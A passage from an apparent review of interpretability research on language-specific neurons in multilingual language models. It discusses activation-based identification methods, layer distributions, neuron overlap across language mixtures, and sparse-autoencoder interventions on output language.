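Researchers usually identify language-specific neurons by when they fire. Trinley and colleagues use a method from Kojima and colleagues (2024), which averages a neuron's activation over each text and measures how well that average separates texts in one language from texts in all others. Kojima and colleagues found such neurons mainly in the first and last layers, with little overlap between languages. Tang and colleagues (2024) also found them concentrated at both ends of the network.

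Trinley and colleagues found a different pattern in Aya-23-8B. The 1,000 most specific neurons were mostly in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp peak in the last layer. The researchers suggest that balanced multilingual training moves language-specific processing toward the output. However, they used sentences in which a program had replaced some words with translations, whereas the earlier work used text in one language. Some of the neurons may respond to the odd mixture of languages, and the difference in layers could come from the text rather than the model.

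They also measured how many active neurons different language mixtures share, after removing the neurons common to all of them. Mixtures based on French shared slightly more than mixtures based on Chinese, even in Chinese-LLaMA, by 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five partner languages (English, Spanish and Italian) use the same script as French, which may be enough to explain the difference.

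A neuron that fires on text in a language doesn't necessarily control whether the model writes in that language. Qian and Scherrer cite work in which manipulating language-specific neurons or subspaces changed the language a model wrote in, but their own experiment with sparse-autoencoder features didn't have that effect. They picked three to seven features per layer that, judging by the texts that activated them most, were related to the languages in question. Removing the features for one language and adding those for English produced English output only 0% to 5% of the time, the same as with no intervention. Patching the full state at the same layers produced English output 76% to 97% of the time. The features may have missed part of what the model uses, but selecting them by activation wasn't enough to change the output language.

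No one appears to have tested whether the top tokens of language-specific neurons belong to the language that activates them. There are good reasons to expect mismatches. Gerstner and Schütze found that many late neurons remove what they detect, so a neuron that fires on French and has French words at the top of its list could be suppressing French. A neuron that raises every French token slightly would be as hard to recognize from its list as the token frequency neurons described earlier. Comparing the average scores of French and English tokens would be a better check.

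The opposite mistake, taking a language-neutral neuron for an English one, is probably more common. In the toy example at the start of this section, a neuron with the output vector (1, 0) writes the concept of a flower and nothing about language. Its list still ranks "flower" (0.9) above 花 (0.7). With a real vocabulary, English variants of the word would probably take up more of the list, making the neuron look English. Ablating it in both English and Chinese text, as in the protocol for the "water" neuron, could correct this impression.
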